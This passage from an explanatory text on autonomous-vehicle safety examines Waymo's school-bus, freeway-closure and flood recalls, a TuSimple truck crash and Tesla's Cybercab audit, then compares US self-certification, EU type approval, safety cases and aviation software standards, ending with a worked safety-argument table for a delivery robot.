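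A safety filter with a different barrier, one that marked the road beside the bus as forbidden while the stop arm was out, could have held the car back whatever the planner proposed. Someone would have had to think of that rule, and perception would have had to keep detecting the arm.

A planner that minimised the tail risk of a collision might have waited, but only if its forecast gave enough weight to the chance of a child running out. Wongpiromsarn's ranked rules, described earlier, address the fault more directly. If waiting for the bus ranks above keeping out of its way, driving on is the worse plan even when the bus seems about to move. Waymo's remedy makes essentially this change.

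### Did the remedy work?

In an email to Waymo titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official cited 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented by late November and asked whether Waymo would stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. According to Axios, five of the incidents reported from Austin took place in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining further cases from January 2026.

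On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified occurred after the software update was complete, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, and that opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

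The word "most" is hard to interpret without the total. Vehicles drove with the original fault for about two months, while the period after the update is much longer and the fleet has been growing. Suppose there were 15 incidents in the two months before the update and 20 in the following eight, when the fleet drove twice as many miles per month. Most incidents would have come after the update, even though the rate per mile had fallen by five sixths. That fall would be evidence that the update helped, but not that it removed the defect.

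The later incidents may also have other causes. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that in one case a remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus. If the software treats an operator's answer as fact, a barrier function will rely on it too.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June 2026 recall followed 13 cases in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. It attributes the Bay Area events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

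The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA acknowledged it on 17 June in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). At that point, Waymo had restricted freeway driving and was still developing the remedy. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one.

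A stability certificate would not have helped here either, because a car can steer precisely between two cones into a lane full of workers. A barrier function keeps the car out of a closed lane only if a person or system has marked the lane as closed, and in Phoenix scene recognition failed to mark it. The closures could have been marked on the map instead, because the road authorities had planned them, and Waymo's remedy includes better information about planned closures. A tail-risk measure would also have missed the danger if the forecast contained no workers.

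Some of the Bay Area cars may have recognised the closure and entered anyway to avoid another hazard. In that case, a barrier around the closed lane would have kept them out, as long as they could still brake or use another lane. If they could do neither, the filter would have had no acceptable command, and engineers would have needed to rank the two dangers.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions. The next day a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".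 Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles.

For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. This narrows their *operational design domain*, the conditions for which a system is designed, which NHTSA defines to include geography, weather and time of day. Narrowing the domain is often the quickest way to make a safety claim true again. Here, the company no longer has to show that its cars recognise closed freeway lanes, although the restriction does not fix the recognition software. A second recall filed at the same time concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo had no remedy for it at the end of November.

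### Floods, a truck and a child

These cases provide little evidence about whether control fails, because a school bus or a closed lane mostly tests recognition and rules. The flood recall of May 2026 comes closer to a failure of control. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a lane that was too flooded to cross, slow down, and still not stop. This description fits either a planner whose plan was to continue or a controller that had too little distance left to stop the car.

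A barrier function suits this problem well. If the software marks the flooded stretch as forbidden, the car must stop before the water, just as the braking robot must stop before the wall. At 45 miles per hour, a car that can brake at 4 metres per second per second needs about 50 metres to stop. If the wet road halves its braking, it needs about 100 metres. A filter can guarantee a stop only if the car detects the flood at least that far away, or drives more slowly in heavy rain. NHTSA describes an interim remedy of this kind, with tighter weather restrictions and updated maps.

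A clearer failure of control occurred in Arizona in April 2022, when a self-driving truck operated by TuSimple veered left on a motorway and hit a concrete barrier. The Wall Street Journal reported that the truck had carried out a steering command that was about two and a half minutes old. The theorems in this field assume that the controller computes each command from the current state, so they don't cover an old command. A barrier filter placed just before the steering could have rejected the command, because it was dangerous regardless of its age. A monitor that compared the truck's tracking error with the certified bound could have warned as soon as the truck left its tube, though perhaps too late to prevent the crash.

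On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the company's report to NHTSA, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The forecast matters more in this case, because a planner can take a hidden child into account only if its forecast includes people the car's sensors can't detect. A barrier function can be stricter and treat every hidden space as if a child might run out of it, but the car would then have to drive very slowly past every parked van.

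### Certification by the manufacturer

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and can then sell them without prior approval. NHTSA may test a vehicle later, investigate defects and order a recall. The school-bus and construction-zone recalls followed this pattern, in which the regulator relies most on evidence from vehicles in service.

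Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and doesn't fit the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). Tesla certified the cars itself and put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. It will examine the technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards do not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

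The audit covers compliance with the vehicle standards, not how well the software drives. A car with compliant brakes and lights can still illegally pass a stopped school bus. A proof about the steering controller would therefore contribute little to this certification.

States can add their own conditions. California has issued permits for driverless testing and deployment since 2018. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 the most significant update since then. The new rules change what data companies must report and give the Department of Motor Vehicles new enforcement tools. The freeway ban in November shows that the state can act on a pattern of incidents before anyone is hurt.

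### Approval before sale

The European Union and many countries outside it use *type approval*, under which an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. UN negotiators have since drafted a regulation for automated driving in general.

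Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer documents the hazards it has identified and how the design deals with them. The authority checks this analysis and runs its own tests on tracks and roads. It also audits the manufacturer's *safety management system*, the procedures for finding hazards, controlling software changes and responding to incidents. After approval, the manufacturer has to report on safety in service.

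An audit of this kind could cover how Waymo tested its August 2025 release around school buses, which a crash-rate comparison or a stability proof would not. Good procedures make such faults less likely, but they don't prove that a particular release has none. A manufacturer could include a certificate in its documentation, though neither regulation requires one.

The EU regulation also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but allows manufacturers to justify another measure. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that is 450 million miles, so no manufacturer can show by testing alone that it meets the target before it sells its first car. It has to combine smaller tests with simulation and analysis, and the result then depends on the assumptions used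 to combine them.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It lists hazards and topics that the argument has to address, requires an independent assessment, and calls for measurable indicators that would show if a claim proved false in service. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a design.

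ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. A sensor may perform as specified and still miss a dark object at night, or the specification may be incomplete. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. The school-bus fault is the kind of hazard the standard covers, because the software ran as its developers had written it.

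Waymo makes the same distinction between a safety case and a crash record. It uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before deployment, then uses crash data to check that the process works. This order is sensible, but it relies heavily on an argument that outsiders can mostly judge only by its results.

Aviation has stricter rules for software, and learned components fit them badly. The usual standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore published guidance in 2024 on *learning assurance*, which extends the checks to the training data, the training process and the network's behaviour on new data. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet more autonomous ones.

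Two other aviation documents fit the methods described here more closely. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some software tests with mathematical proofs, a precedent for computer-checked certificates. ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a trusted backup when needed, as in the Simplex architecture. Developers then need the strongest evidence for the monitor and the backup, and can accept weaker evidence for the learned component.

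### A short safety argument

Suppose a company wants to show that its delivery robot hits a pedestrian on at most one trip in 10,000, or 100 in a million. Its engineers divide the claim into four parts and allot some of the risk to each, using invented figures:

| Claim | Evidence | Collisions per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops in time if its brakes, its perception and the forecast are all within their limits | Barrier function, checked by computer | 0 |
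| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | 300 test stops without a failure; one trip in 500 needs full braking | At most 20 |
| Perception detects people in the robot's path early enough | 30,000 test encounters without a miss; one trip in five has such an encounter | At most 20 |
| People rarely step out within the stopping distance | Risk calculation from recorded pedestrian movements | 30 |

The 300 stops limit the chance of weak brakes to about 1%, and one trip in 500 depends on the brakes, which gives a limit of 20 in a million trips. For perception, the same calculation gives a limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters, which is also 20 in a million trips. Adding these to the 30 in a million that depends on the pedestrian forecast gives a total of 70, which is below the target. Each test limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The figure of 30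 has no confidence level because it depends on how well the forecast describes real pedestrians.

Monitoring can show whether these figures stay true. The robot can record how hard it brakes in every emergency stop, which would give about 100 measurements in 50,000 trips. It can also record how often people move faster than the forecast allowed. Completing 30,000 representative trips with no collision would support the overall target without relying on any of the assumptions in the table. However, monitoring can prevent the first collision caused by a wrong assumption only if it detects the problem early enough for the robot to slow down.

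This argument leaves several claims unsupported. The robot could drive through the tape around a gas leak and still satisfy every row, because no row covers closed pavements. Nothing in the table limits how severe an injury would be. The evidence can't settle whether one collision in 10,000 trips is acceptable, which is a decision for the authorities and the people who use the pavement. It also can't prove that the engineers thought of every way the robot could hit someone. An independent assessor may find a hazard they missed, or may miss it too.

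After a software update, engineers have to redo parts of the safety argument. If the company replaces only the forecasting network, the proof and the brake tests remain valid, but the engineers have to repeat the risk calculation and retest every feature that uses the forecasts, including features they did not change. Waymo's August 2025 release changed the predictions, and the fault appeared in an older feature for keeping out of a bus's way.
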